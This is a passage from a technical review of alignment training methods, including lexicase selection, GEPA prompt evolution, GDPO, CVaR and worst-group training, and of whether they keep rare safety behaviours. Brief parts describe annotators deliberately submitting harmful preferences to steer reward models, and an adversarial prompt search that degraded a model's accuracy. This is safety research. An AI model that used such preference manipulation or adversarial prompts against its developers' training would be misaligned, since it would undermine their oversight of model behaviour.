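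A reward function that penalizes harm on one prompt tends to penalize it on similar prompts, which probably helped POPL find coherent points of view. That consistency comes from the model's features. The selection procedure treats each preference separately and has no information about which ones came from the same person. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves a related limit, that pairwise comparisons alone are not enough to determine how large each group is. Recording annotators' identities would help with both problems, since a developer could then use each annotator's full set of preferences as one case.

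### Work since 2024

Boldi presented POPL at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024 and at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in 2025. *Publications*, a list of the researcher's work under the name Bahlous-Boldi, includes no later paper on preference learning, and no one else seems to have published a replication of the language-model experiment. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) cites POPL as a way to produce a range of Pareto-optimal models but doesn't retest it.

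Other researchers have since addressed the same problem without lexicase selection. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes a reward model with several internal experts and a router that assigns preferences to them. The researchers tested it on simulated control tasks, increasing the number of annotators while keeping the total number of comparisons fixed. As annotators with conflicting standards joined, reward models without separate experts got worse, while PrefMoE's results barely changed. This supports the idea that specialists help with conflicting preferences, and it shows that a single model trained by gradient descent can contain such specialists.

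*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu) evolves a population of small add-on modules that change a language model's behaviour. It keeps the modules that no other module dominates on the three objectives of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. This goes further than POPL because the candidates are versions of the language model itself. But with only three objectives, a rare safety case can still have almost no effect on the harmlessness score. *EGGROLL-IPO* (Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues) uses an evolutionary method in which each computer reports only one number about the variant it tested, so different computers can apply different people's preferences. Methods of this kind usually combine all the reports into one update of one model, which is also a form of averaging.

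In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) fits a small reward model for each annotator and lets a jury of these models vote on candidate responses. This requires knowing who made each comparison, but the voting rule is explicit, so a developer can inspect and change it. In a proof of concept with simulated annotators, both the voting rule and the make-up of the jury substantially affected the outcome. However, if only one model in ten penalises a dangerous response, most voting rules will still favour the other nine.

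### Protecting harmful preferences

POPL can protect harmful preferences for the same reason that lexicase selection protects mislabelled cases. If an annotator prefers an answer that explains how to hurt someone, and only one reward function ranks that answer higher, that function becomes a parent whenever the preference comes first in the ordering. Freedman's simulated annotators include a whole 16th-century group whose members mostly count equality against a response, and POPL would treat their preferences the same as anyone else's.

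Someone could exploit lexicase selection by deliberately submitting bad preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that ordinary preference learning already gives annotators a reason to misreport, because exaggerating can shift the Borda count. Under lexicase selection, a person who supplies 5% of the comparisons decides the first filter in 5% of selections, and the other annotators can't outvote that person in those selections.

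How much harm this does depends on how the developer uses the population. Boldi and colleagues suggest that a developer could use a few of each user's preferences to choose a reward function for that user. Someone who wants help with a crime could then end up with a model trained to provide it. This could be serious, since the reward model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful response in more than half of the jailbreak pairs.

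Scoring by the 10th percentile is safer than averaging because a response scores well only if roughly 90 of the 100 reward functions rate it highly, so a few high ratings can't get a harmful answer selected. But the rule doesn't distinguish between good and bad reasons for a low rating. If 15 reward functions penalize respectful answers about a minority group, their ratings can block those answers. If only five penalize an answer for a real medical danger, the 10th percentile falls among the other 95 and may not reflect the danger. Using the 1st percentile would catch it, but would also let nearly any single eccentric reward function block a response.

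Boldi and colleagues acknowledge that catering to specific groups could reinforce prejudice, and they call for safeguards but don't test any. As with mislabelled cases, the scores alone aren't enough to go on, so somebody has to decide which preferences deserve protection. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as a normative question about what aligning a model to "the people" means when people disagree.

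One way to handle conflicting preferences is to treat each one as evidence about whether a response is harmful, which is how *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* interprets Anthropic's early work. The developer should then investigate even a lone objection, but can reject it if it turns out to be a mistake or a prejudice. This seems the better approach for safety, where annotators often disagree because one of them knows something the others don't. It works less well for disagreements about taste or politics, where there may be no fact to discover.

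Models that represent disagreement could help developers find preferences worth investigating. DPL measures how much of the variation in scores the responses themselves explain. In the mean-and-variance version, this measure was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the two were combined, so the model detected the conflict without information identifying it. In a talk, *Preference Learning in Alignment*, one of the researchers called detecting such conflicts the method's main use. A developer could use POPL's population in the same way, by sending reviewers the responses on which its reward functions differ most. The reviewers could then discard a preference for a harmful answer and write more comparisons about a danger that only one annotator had noticed.

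## Prompts and language models kept for their results on single cases

A language model's behaviour depends on its instructions as well as its weights, and instructions are much easier to vary. One copy of the model can run many candidate prompts. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) evolves prompts in this way and picks parents only from those that are best on at least one example.

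### How GEPA works

GEPA improves systems that call a language model one or more times, each time with its own prompt. It does not change the model's weights. A question-answering system, for instance, may use one prompt to write a search query and another to summarize the results.

1. Split the training examples into a feedback set and a selection set. Put the original system into a pool and score it on the whole selection set.
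2. Choose a parent from the pool by the rule described below.
3. Pick one of the parent's prompts, taking them in turn. Run the parent on three examples from the feedback set and record its responses, its scores and any written feedback, such as an error message from a compiler.
4. Show all this to a language model and ask it for a better prompt.
5. Run the changed system on the same three examples. Discard it unless its average score beats the parent's.
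6. If it does, add it to the pool and score it on the whole selection set.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the candidate with the best average on the selection set.

To choose a parent, GEPA finds the best score on each selection example and every candidate that reached it. It drops candidates that another one dominates. If $f_i$ is the number of examples on which a remaining candidate $i$ is best, its chance of becoming the parent is

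$$P(i) = \frac{f_i}{\sum_k f_k}$$

This resembles lexicase selection, but the two rules can choose quite differently. Suppose four prompts have scores between 0 and 1 on three cases, the third of which is a rare safety case. The last three columns show each prompt's chance of becoming the parent.

| Prompt | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 (safety) | Average | Always the best average | GEPA | Lexicase |
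|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.63 | 0 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| Q | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 1 | 1/5 | 0 |
| R | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| S | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/3 |

Q, the best prompt on average, never wins under lexicase selection, because P beats it on case 2 and R beats it on case 3. GEPA can select Q because it ties for the best score on case 1. The specialist S does better under lexicase selection, where the safety case comes first a third of the time. Under GEPA, all three prompts that tie on case 1 get full credit for it, which lowers S's chance of being selected.

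The dilution gets worse as the pool grows. Suppose 19 prompts each pass about 990 of 1,000 pass-or-fail cases, none of them dominates another, and a twentieth prompt passes only the rare safety case. Lexicase selection picks the twentieth about once in 1,000 selections, while GEPA picks it about once in 19,000. Plexicase avoids this by giving every case an equal share of the selection probability. But GEPA never removes a prompt from the pool, so a specialist can't be lost by chance, as it can when each round replaces the whole population.

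Steps 5 and 7 of GEPA still rely on averages. If the feedback set has 150 examples, the three used in step 5 include a particular example only 2% of the time. A new prompt that is better only on that example will therefore usually show no improvement, and GEPA will discard it without scoring it on the selection set. In the example above, step 7 would return Q even though it scores only 0.2 on the safety case.

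### Choosing parents by single cases or by the average

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA's rule with two alternatives, keeping everything else the same. One always improves the prompt with the best average, and the other, beam search, works from the four prompts with the best averages. They tested all three on four tasks with the language model Qwen3 8B. HotpotQA and HoVer require facts from several Wikipedia articles, IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output, and PUPA tests privacy. The table also includes GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that trains the model's weights.

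| Method | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 48.8 |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 35.9 | 38.7 | 86.7 | 51.1 |
| Best average | 58.3 | 30.4 | 45.3 | 85.5 | 54.9 |
| Beam search | 57.3 | 36.4 | 41.0 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| GEPA's rule | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 61.3 |

GEPA's selection rule gained roughly twice as much as always revising the prompt with the best average score, and it did best on all four tasks. Agrawal and colleagues explain the difference with one search history, in which the best-average rule produced a single improvement and then kept revising the same prompt without success until the budget ran out.

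This is good evidence against always building on the prompt with the best average, but weaker evidence that results on single cases are what matters. Agrawal and colleagues did not try picking parents at random from the pool, which would also have spread the search over many prompts. They also report one score per task and don't show how much it varies between runs, and that variation can be large.

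The comparison with reinforcement learning provides less evidence about selection. GEPA averaged 54.9 over six tasks and GRPO averaged 48.9, although GRPO used 24,000 test runs per task and GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. GRPO did better on a set of competition mathematics problems, by 38 to 32. GEPA's language model could read written feedback about what went wrong, while GRPO learned only from scores. That difference could explain GEPA's lead even if the selection rule contributed nothing.

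An optional step called Merge deliberately combines specialists, which Helmuth and colleagues suggested for evolved programs but did not test. It looks for two descendants of the same system with improvements in different prompts, and builds a new system that uses both improved prompts. Merge raised the six-task average from 65.2 to 66.4 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, but lowered it from 54.9 to 52.4 with Qwen3 8B, mostly because of a ten-point drop on IFBench. It can't combine two strengths that belong in the same prompt.

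### Lexicase selection of prompts

*SEPO* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses lexicase selection to choose 80% of the parent prompts and picks the rest at random. It divides each prompt into numbered steps with rules under each, and usually edits one step at a time. It records which training examples each edit fixed or broke, and gives this record to the language model that writes the next edit. A new prompt must first beat its parent on three examples. It then joins the pool if it solves an example that no other prompt has solved, is shorter than its parent, or has a higher total score.

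In one run on a word-sorting task, an edit to the prompt told the model not to check its sorted list again, since checking had caused endless repetition. The edit fixed five training examples and broke five others, leaving the total unchanged at 32 out of 50. SEPO still kept the new prompt because it solved an example that no other prompt had solved, and it became the final prompt of the run.

Ma and colleagues also ran SEPO with other ways of choosing parents, three times on each of five tasks. Lexicase selection averaged 61.1% on new examples and GEPA's rule 60.2%, which is too close to rank because the standard deviation with lexicase selection was 2.2 points. SEPO averaged 56.4% when it kept only the best prompt and always improved that one. Keeping several prompts clearly helped, but the comparison again included no run with purely random parents.

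Over 14 tasks, SEPO beat GEPA by 3.1 points with one model and 2.2 with another, though most of that lead probably comes from how SEPO edits prompts. In the same experiments, GEPA's score on the word-sorting task had a standard deviation of 18 points over three runs. The 6.4-point average lead of GEPA's rule in the earlier comparison may therefore be partly luck. Both studies measured average accuracy on new examples, and neither checked whether the final prompt kept the rare abilities found during the search.

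### Protein structures

Mutant Group Policy Optimization adds evolutionary search to the training of a model's weights. In *MGPO*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3.5-4B to write a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino-acid sequence. They compared nine search procedures, including epsilon-lexicase selection, but the method's main results come from one of the other eight.

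For each protein, the model generates eight structures, and seven rounds of mutation add 56 variants. The epsilon-lexicase version selects which structures survive by treating each part of the reward as a separate case: agreement with the known structure's code, two measures of how well the shapes match, and correct format. One more case rewards novelty.

Zhang and colleagues compared the nine procedures before training, by the structures each search found. A plain genetic algorithm that keeps the structures with the highest total rewards ended with the best average accuracy, and a method that selects for both quality and variety found the best single structures. Epsilon-lexicase selection was best on neither measure, and Zhang and colleagues report no results for a model trained with it.

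MGPO's gains come mainly from changing what each variant is compared with. Normally, training discourages a variant whose reward is below the average of all the variants. MGPO sorts the variants into three groups of similar structures and compares each variant's reward with its own group's average. If a group averages 0.5, a variant that scores 0.6 counts as an improvement even when the overall average is 0.7.

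On a standard measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.703 before MGPO training and 0.743 after it. The same procedure with one overall average reached only 0.715, below the 0.728 that GRPO reached with the same number of scored structures. With the overall average, the variety of the model's outputs also fell by more than half on 26% of the test proteins, compared with 6% under MGPO. So a single average can hold back progress in a weaker group, and a developer can fix this without lexicase selection.

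The candidates in this work are outputs for one protein, not whole models. Selecting among a language model's responses to one prompt can't protect performance on a rarer prompt, but it could help where a rubric averages over criteria. In the earlier example, a response that failed only the safety criterion had a higher average than a safe one that missed two style criteria. Lexicase selection over the criteria would choose the safe response a third of the time, when the random order puts the safety criterion before both style criteria. A developer who cares about safety would do better to apply that criterion first every time.

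### No direct test on safety behaviours

No published study seems to have tested whether lexicase selection keeps a rare safety behaviour in a language model. Geiger and colleagues describe lexicase selection as underexplored even in the broader area of evolutionary search that uses language models to generate candidates. They think it could help there because language models tend to generate similar candidates, which makes the search settle on a solution too early.

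The closest evidence comes from PUPA, a privacy task in which a trusted model rewrites a user's request to remove personal details, sends it to a more powerful model that the user doesn't trust, and then rewrites the reply. GEPA's rule scored 91.9 and the best-average rule 85.5. But each score combines the quality of the answer with the amount of personal information that leaked, so a good answer can offset a leak. The results are also averages over 221 test requests, so a serious leak in a few of them could go unnoticed.

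Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, to find instructions that make a model fail. Their search added harmless trivia to a mathematics prompt, such as the fact that honey never spoils. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, because it mostly ended its responses with the words "final answer" in brackets instead of the answer itself. They suggest using such prompts as tests or in safety training, which could supply cases a developer had not thought of.

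### Evolution strategies

A population of full-sized language models might sound out of reach, but researchers already train with something like one. In evolution strategies, each training step makes $N$ copies of a model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores them all. It then moves the original model toward the noise that scored well:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\, \epsilon_i$$

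Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\epsilon_i$ is the noise in copy $i$, $z_i$ is that copy's reward relative to the other copies, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The method doesn't need the memory that gradient descent uses to trace errors back through the model.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared this method with GRPO, using the same amount of compute for each, in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. They measured how often a single response was right, and also coverage, their term for how often at least one of 32 responses was right. The table gives averages over six tasks for the first three models and over four sets of mathematics problems for the last.

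| Model | One response: before | GRPO | ES | Any of 32: before | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 42.9% | 41.5% | 80.2% | 79.9% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 78.6% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1% | 61.0% | 59.6% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 47.7% | 52.9% | 49.9% | 77.4% | 78.0% | 78.9% |

GRPO improved single responses more than evolution strategies did, but it reduced coverage in three of the four models. Evolution strategies raised coverage slightly in all four. Ba and colleagues argue that noisy copies of the model differ in which problems they can solve, and that under some conditions the updated model keeps part of this variety.

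Better coverage is of limited use for safety. It means that further reinforcement learning can still find a right response, but a user normally sees only one response, and a model with more varied responses might also fail in more varied ways. A safety test would have to require that all 32 responses be safe, rather than at least one.

Evolution strategies also do not preserve specialists. They average each copy's reward over prompts, average over the copies to compute the update, and then discard all the copies. If one copy in 32 handles a rare emergency correctly, its average reward hardly changes, so its noise gets almost no extra weight in the update.

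Evolution strategies could also have the opposite effect. They moved the weights more than 40 times as far as GRPO did, and Ba and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes part of this movement to random drift in directions that barely affect reward. A rare safety behaviour barely affects average reward, so this drift could damage it. Abilities outside the training mostly survived, but none of the tests covered safety.

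The findings on population size are more encouraging. According to *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), an earlier study trained language models using evolution strategies with a population of 30, although researchers had long assumed that the method needed thousands. Ba and colleagues found that larger models need even fewer copies. After 300 updates, using 16 copies instead of 64 lowered reward by 3.5 percentage points for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but by only 0.3 points for one with 3 billion. These numbers don't apply to lexicase selection, because it needs enough selections for each specialist to be chosen, while evolution strategies need only enough copies to estimate one direction of improvement.

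### Twenty large models

The table shows how long a specialist that depends on a single case would last if a developer could train 20 language models per round. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier survival calculation.

| Number of cases | Chance of losing the specialist in one round | Chance of lasting 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2% | 89% |
| 10 | 12% | 27% |
| 20 | 36% | 1% |
| 200 | 90% | practically 0 |
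| 1,000 | 98% | practically 0 |

A set of twenty models could keep about five specialists long enough to be useful. So a developer with 1,000 safety prompts might group them into five batches and filter on the batch averages, but each average would cover 200 prompts and could hide a failure on any one of them.

Storing every specialist, as GEPA does with prompts, ensures that none are lost. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so hundreds would fit on ordinary disks. But a stored specialist is only useful if new models are trained from it. With 1,000 cases and 20 selections per round, a specialist that depends on one case to be selected would wait 50 rounds on average, and the developer would have trained about 1,000 large models by then. Reserving some of the 20 selections for known safety cases would shorten the wait for specialists in those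 cases, but would leave fewer selections for the other cases. Without a shortcut like this, lexicase selection over full-sized models looks impractical.

Prompts are the cheapest alternative. Ma and colleagues estimate that one SEPO run costs about 17 cents at May 2026 list prices, and GEPA's runs with GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 in total. A developer can also evolve prompts on a small model and use them on a larger one. Prompts that GEPA evolved with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0 to 62.0, close to the 65.2 it reached with prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

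A prompt can't add an ability that the model lacks. In the word-sorting task, the model using SEPO's best prompt got 79% of lists right when they had at most five words, but only 31% when they had 16 or more. Similarly, a prompt that tells a model to look for medical emergencies may not help if the model doesn't recognise them. Users may also find ways around instructions more easily than around trained behaviour.

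Adapters, the small sets of added weights that *EvoPref* evolves, can teach a model more than a prompt can. The ones that Agrawal and colleagues trained with GRPO have about 0.5% as many weights as Qwen3 8B, so 20 of them take up about a tenth of the space of one full model. Each adapter still needs training and testing, and testing would take most of the compute if there were many safety prompts. *EvoPref* selects its adapters on three broad averages, and replacing those with results on individual safety prompts would be a fairly direct way to test lexicase selection on safety behaviour.

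Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during an ordinary training run, need no extra training. If a model learns to notice emergencies early in training and later loses the ability, an older checkpoint may still have it. Comparing checkpoints prompt by prompt would reveal the loss even while average reward keeps rising, and the developer could resume training from a checkpoint saved before the loss. But checkpoints from one run all come from a single lineage, so they vary much less than a real population would.

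Developers can also merge two models trained from the same starting model by averaging their weights. Merging takes almost no compute and might combine the strengths of a safety specialist and a better all-rounder, but it might equally weaken the specialist's rare behaviour. The developer would have to test the merged model several times on each of the specialist's cases before discarding either parent.

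## Changing the average while keeping ordinary gradient training

A developer who lacks the compute for a population of models can change how training combines a single model's scores. Random case weights won't help, because the expected gradient is still the gradient of the average, and the rectified penalty on unsafe responses only removes the credit for safe ones. Newer methods normalize each reward separately, train on the worst outcomes, or shift training toward the group of prompts on which the model does worst. These methods need far less compute than lexicase selection, and researchers have tested them on language models.

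### Normalizing each reward separately

GRPO, which Agrawal and colleagues compared with GEPA, samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. If a response earns several rewards, such as one for being helpful and one for being safe, developers usually add them up first. The training signal for response $j$, called its advantage, is then

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

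where $R_j$ is the response's total reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed in *GDPO* that this formula erases useful differences. Suppose the group has two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. If the totals are 0 and 1, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71, and the better response gets no extra credit for earning both rewards.

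GDPO normalizes each reward within the group before summing the results. When two responses have totals of 0 and 1, they tie on one reward, which contributes nothing, and the other reward gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. When the totals are 0 and 2, both rewards contribute, and the advantages are −1.41 and 1.41. A final step rescales the advantages across the batch, which preserves the difference between the two cases.

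Separate normalization also penalizes a rare violation more heavily. Suppose seven of eight responses are safe and four are helpful, including the unsafe one. GRPO gives the unsafe helpful response the same advantage as a safe unhelpful one, because both have a total reward of 1. GDPO gives the unsafe helpful response an advantage of −1.54 and a safe unhelpful one −0.58. Like fitness sharing in evolved programs, GDPO gives a result more weight when it is unusual in the group.

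GDPO still loses some trade-offs. If every response in the group is either helpful or safe but never both, each response's two normalized rewards sum to zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Liu, Dong and colleagues present a three-response example of this kind as one that GDPO resolves, but their formula gives all three responses an advantage of zero.

In their experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for correct format. Over five runs, GDPO gave an average accuracy of 32.8% and a correct-format rate of 80.7%, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. On AIME competition problems, with rewards for correct answers and for staying under a length limit, a small DeepSeek model got 29.4% right after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. Results were more mixed for larger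 models and for programming. In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to image captions with three graded rewards and also found it better than GRPO.

Both groups still had to set the reward weights by hand, and changing a weight can have little effect. When Liu, Dong and colleagues cut the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5, the model exceeded the length limit about as often as before, because staying short was much easier than solving the problem. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

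### When other rewards outweigh a violation

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, object that no amount of progress on a task should make up for a safety failure. GDPO allows this trade-off. In the example with eight responses, the safety reward contributes −2.47 to the unsafe response's advantage. If there are three other rewards, each earned by half of the group, and the unsafe response earns all three, each adds 0.94. The response's total advantage is then 0.33, so training makes it more likely.

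Song and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to care for simulated dementia patients. A separate judge marks each dialogue as safe or as a violation. A safe dialogue keeps the advantage computed from the other rewards, while a violation gets a fixed negative advantage regardless of its other rewards. If that penalty is large enough, a violation ranks below every safe dialogue in the group.

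| Training | Dialogues with a violation | Caregiving quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 11.5% | 0.67 |
| GDPO | 7.6% | 0.74 |
| GDPO with veto | 2.8% | 0.72 |
| Full method | 2.1% | 0.82 |

The full method also uses ranks in place of standard deviations and adds a reward for each turn that calms the patient. Without the veto, these two changes left the violation rate at 6.8%, so the veto accounts for most of the gain in safety. The veto reduced quality slightly, but the other changes more than made up for it. The scores come from a language-model judge on 200 test scenarios, too few to show much about very rare violations.

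The veto also suits rubrics that average safety with style, because it applies the safety criterion first in every comparison. But it compares only responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't give rare prompts more weight in training.

### Training on the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average of the worst outcomes. For a fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, it is the mean of the worst $\alpha$ of the distribution. Suppose a model gives ten equally likely responses to a prompt, nine with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of −5. The ordinary average is 0.4. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the measure covers the worst two responses and comes to −2, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ it is −5. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, training on this measure becomes training on the worst case. For training, researchers often use the equivalent form

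$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - Z,\, 0)\big]\Big\}$$

where $Z$ is the reward and the best $\eta$ is the threshold below which the tail begins.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, build on an earlier method called risk-averse RLHF, which takes the worst responses to each prompt and then averages over the prompts:

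$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y)\big)\Big], \qquad Y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$$

Here $G$ is the reward minus the usual penalty for drift. This makes an occasional bad response to a prompt count for more, but the outer average still lets good results on common prompts offset failure on a rare one.

Training on the tail improved the worst responses. Liu, Wu and colleagues trained the tiny language model Pythia-70M at several fixed values of $\alpha$ and scored its worst responses for harmfulness, with higher scores meaning less harm. On the worst fifth of responses, a model trained at $\alpha = 0.1$ scored 8.48, while one trained at $\alpha = 0.9$, which is close to ordinary averaging, scored 5.57. The $\alpha = 0.1$ model was also slightly ahead on the worst 80%, by 9.14 to 8.74. On a task of writing positive film reviews, it scored lower on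 the worst 80%, 0.79 against 0.89, though the results varied a lot between runs.

Their own contribution is a single model that takes $\alpha$ as input, so a developer can choose the level of caution after training. On the worst fifth of responses it scored 8.54, almost as high as a model trained for that level alone (8.58). Compared with risk-averse training at one fixed level, it needed 15 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of 13 and took 8% more time. They did not compare its memory use or time with those of ordinary training. A small $\alpha$ leaves little to learn from, because a group of eight responses contains, on average, less than one from the worst tenth.

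Liu, Wu and colleagues report that no field that uses the measure has an accepted procedure for choosing $\alpha$. *RiskPO* (2025), another tail-based method for language models, takes two such levels and a weight as fixed inputs. Chittepu and colleagues avoid choosing a level by imposing a stricter requirement, that the trained model be no more likely than the starting model to exceed any given cost. This still compares two overall distributions, so a model could get worse on one prompt if it improved enough on others.

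### Training on the worst group

Worst-group training divides the cases into groups and improves the group with the highest average loss. Its full name is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. *CTC-DRO* (2025), which applies it to speech recognition in several languages, describes the target as

$$\min_{\theta}\, \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big] \;=\; \min_{\theta}\, \max_{q}\, \sum_{g} q_g\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

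where $P_g$ is the data in group $g$ and the weights $q_g$ add up to 1. The usual algorithm alternates between two steps. It raises the weights of groups with high losses, then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. When researchers use rewards instead of losses, they maximize the lowest group reward, hence the name maximin.

The method protects only the groups a developer has defined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the main weaknesses: a group missing from the training data gets no protection, failures can go unnoticed in a broad group, and the average loss of a tiny group is unreliable. A rare safety case in a large group called "medical questions" would get little more protection than under ordinary averaging.

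Giving the case its own group creates other problems. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), large networks can memorize the examples in a small group, which lowers the training loss without teaching the general rule. Developers counter this with strong regularization and early stopping. They also add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, so the amount added for a group of one is ten times that for a group of 100.

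*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) identifies a difficulty that reinforcement learning adds. When all responses to a prompt fail, or all succeed, their advantages are zero. GRPO's loss therefore can't show which tasks are doing badly, and raising the weight of a failing task may have no effect. Ramesh and colleagues instead set the weights from the rewards and keep sampling until each task supplies its intended share of useful prompts.

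Strict maximin training also went wrong in their experiments. Nearly all the weight went to the worst task and stayed there until another task became worse, so the other tasks got almost no training. Their final method also considers how fast each task is improving. Its accuracy on the worst task was 16 to 28 percentage points higher than with GRPO and 6 points higher than with DAPO, a GRPO variant that discards prompts without a training signal. Its average accuracy was competitive.

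*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the approach that needs little compute. At each step, the algorithm scores each data source by its recent loss, plus a bonus if it hasn't been sampled lately, and trains on the source with the highest score. The table compares this method with sampling all sources equally, showing percent accuracy on the worst source and on average.

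| Training | Model | Equal sampling: worst | Average | Worst-source: worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Llama3.1-8B | 22.1 | 26.0 | 24.2 | 25.3 |
| Preference pairs | Qwen2.5-3B | 76.8 | 80.5 | 79.3 | 81.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, puzzles | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.9 | 29.0 | 21.8 | 28.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, common sense | GLM4-9B | 77.9 | 84.1 | 84.9 | 87.7 |

The worst source improved every time, and the average fell slightly in two of the four settings. A training step took 21.94 seconds instead of 21.90. But each experiment had between two and four sources, all large. In Zang and colleagues' theoretical bound, the gap to the best possible result grows with the fourth root of the ratio of sources to steps. Keeping the same bound with 1,000 single-prompt groups instead of four sources would take 250 times as many steps.

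*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups prompts without labels, by how often the model has recently solved them, and shifts training toward the harder groups. On mathematics problems, this raised the share of prompts with at least one right response in eight by 9% to 13% relative to GRPO. This measure of difficulty suits mathematics better than safety, because a prompt counts as solved if one response in eight is right, even if the other seven are dangerous.

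### Noise mistaken for the worst case

Training on the worst group makes errors in the scores more harmful. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) documented this in November for a small model trained to imitate three specialist models in mathematics, programming and instruction following. In 145 steps of standard worst-group training, the domain that counted as worst changed 52 times. On more than half of the steps without a spike, the gap between the worst domain and the next worst was smaller than the noise.

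A burst of unusually high losses then raised the weight of programming from 0.30 to 0.56. The weight stayed high until the end of training, even after programming was no longer the worst domain. In a version that compared raw losses, programming eventually got all of the training because its losses were naturally larger. Instruction following got almost none, even though it had fallen furthest from its own best level.

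Chen and colleagues changed the training algorithm so that it shifts training only when differences clearly exceed the noise, limits how far one extreme loss can move the weights, and measures each domain against its own best result so far. The trained model came first on most of the six benchmarks.

Measuring a fall from the best level suits the concern about rare safety behaviours well, because it detects a behaviour the model had and is losing. It would also ignore a mislabelled or impossible case the model never gets right. For the same reason, it doesn't help with a safety behaviour the model hasn't yet learned.

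### One hundred cases

If training could produce a model that did well on every case, all the methods would prefer it, so comparing them matters only when doing better on some cases means doing worse on others. For example, suppose there are 99 ordinary cases and one rare safety case, case 100, and training could end with either of two models. Model X gives the right response 99% of the time on every ordinary case and never on case 100. Model Y is right 95% of the time on every ordinary case and 90% of the time on case 100.

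| Method | Score of X | Score of Y | Favours | Weight of case 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.980 | 0.950 | X | 1% |
| Average, case 100 counted five times | 0.942 | 0.948 | Y | 5% |
| GRPO or GDPO | 2.91 | 2.69 | X | 1% |
| Worst tenth of responses to each case | 0.891 | 0.495 | X | 1% |
| Worst five cases | 0.792 | 0.940 | Y | 20% |
| Worst group, case 100 on its own | 0 | 0.900 | Y | up to 100% |
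| Worst group, case 100 among 50 | 0.970 | 0.949 | X | up to 2% |
| Lexicase selection | 99% of selections | 1% of selections | keeps both | first in 1% of selections |

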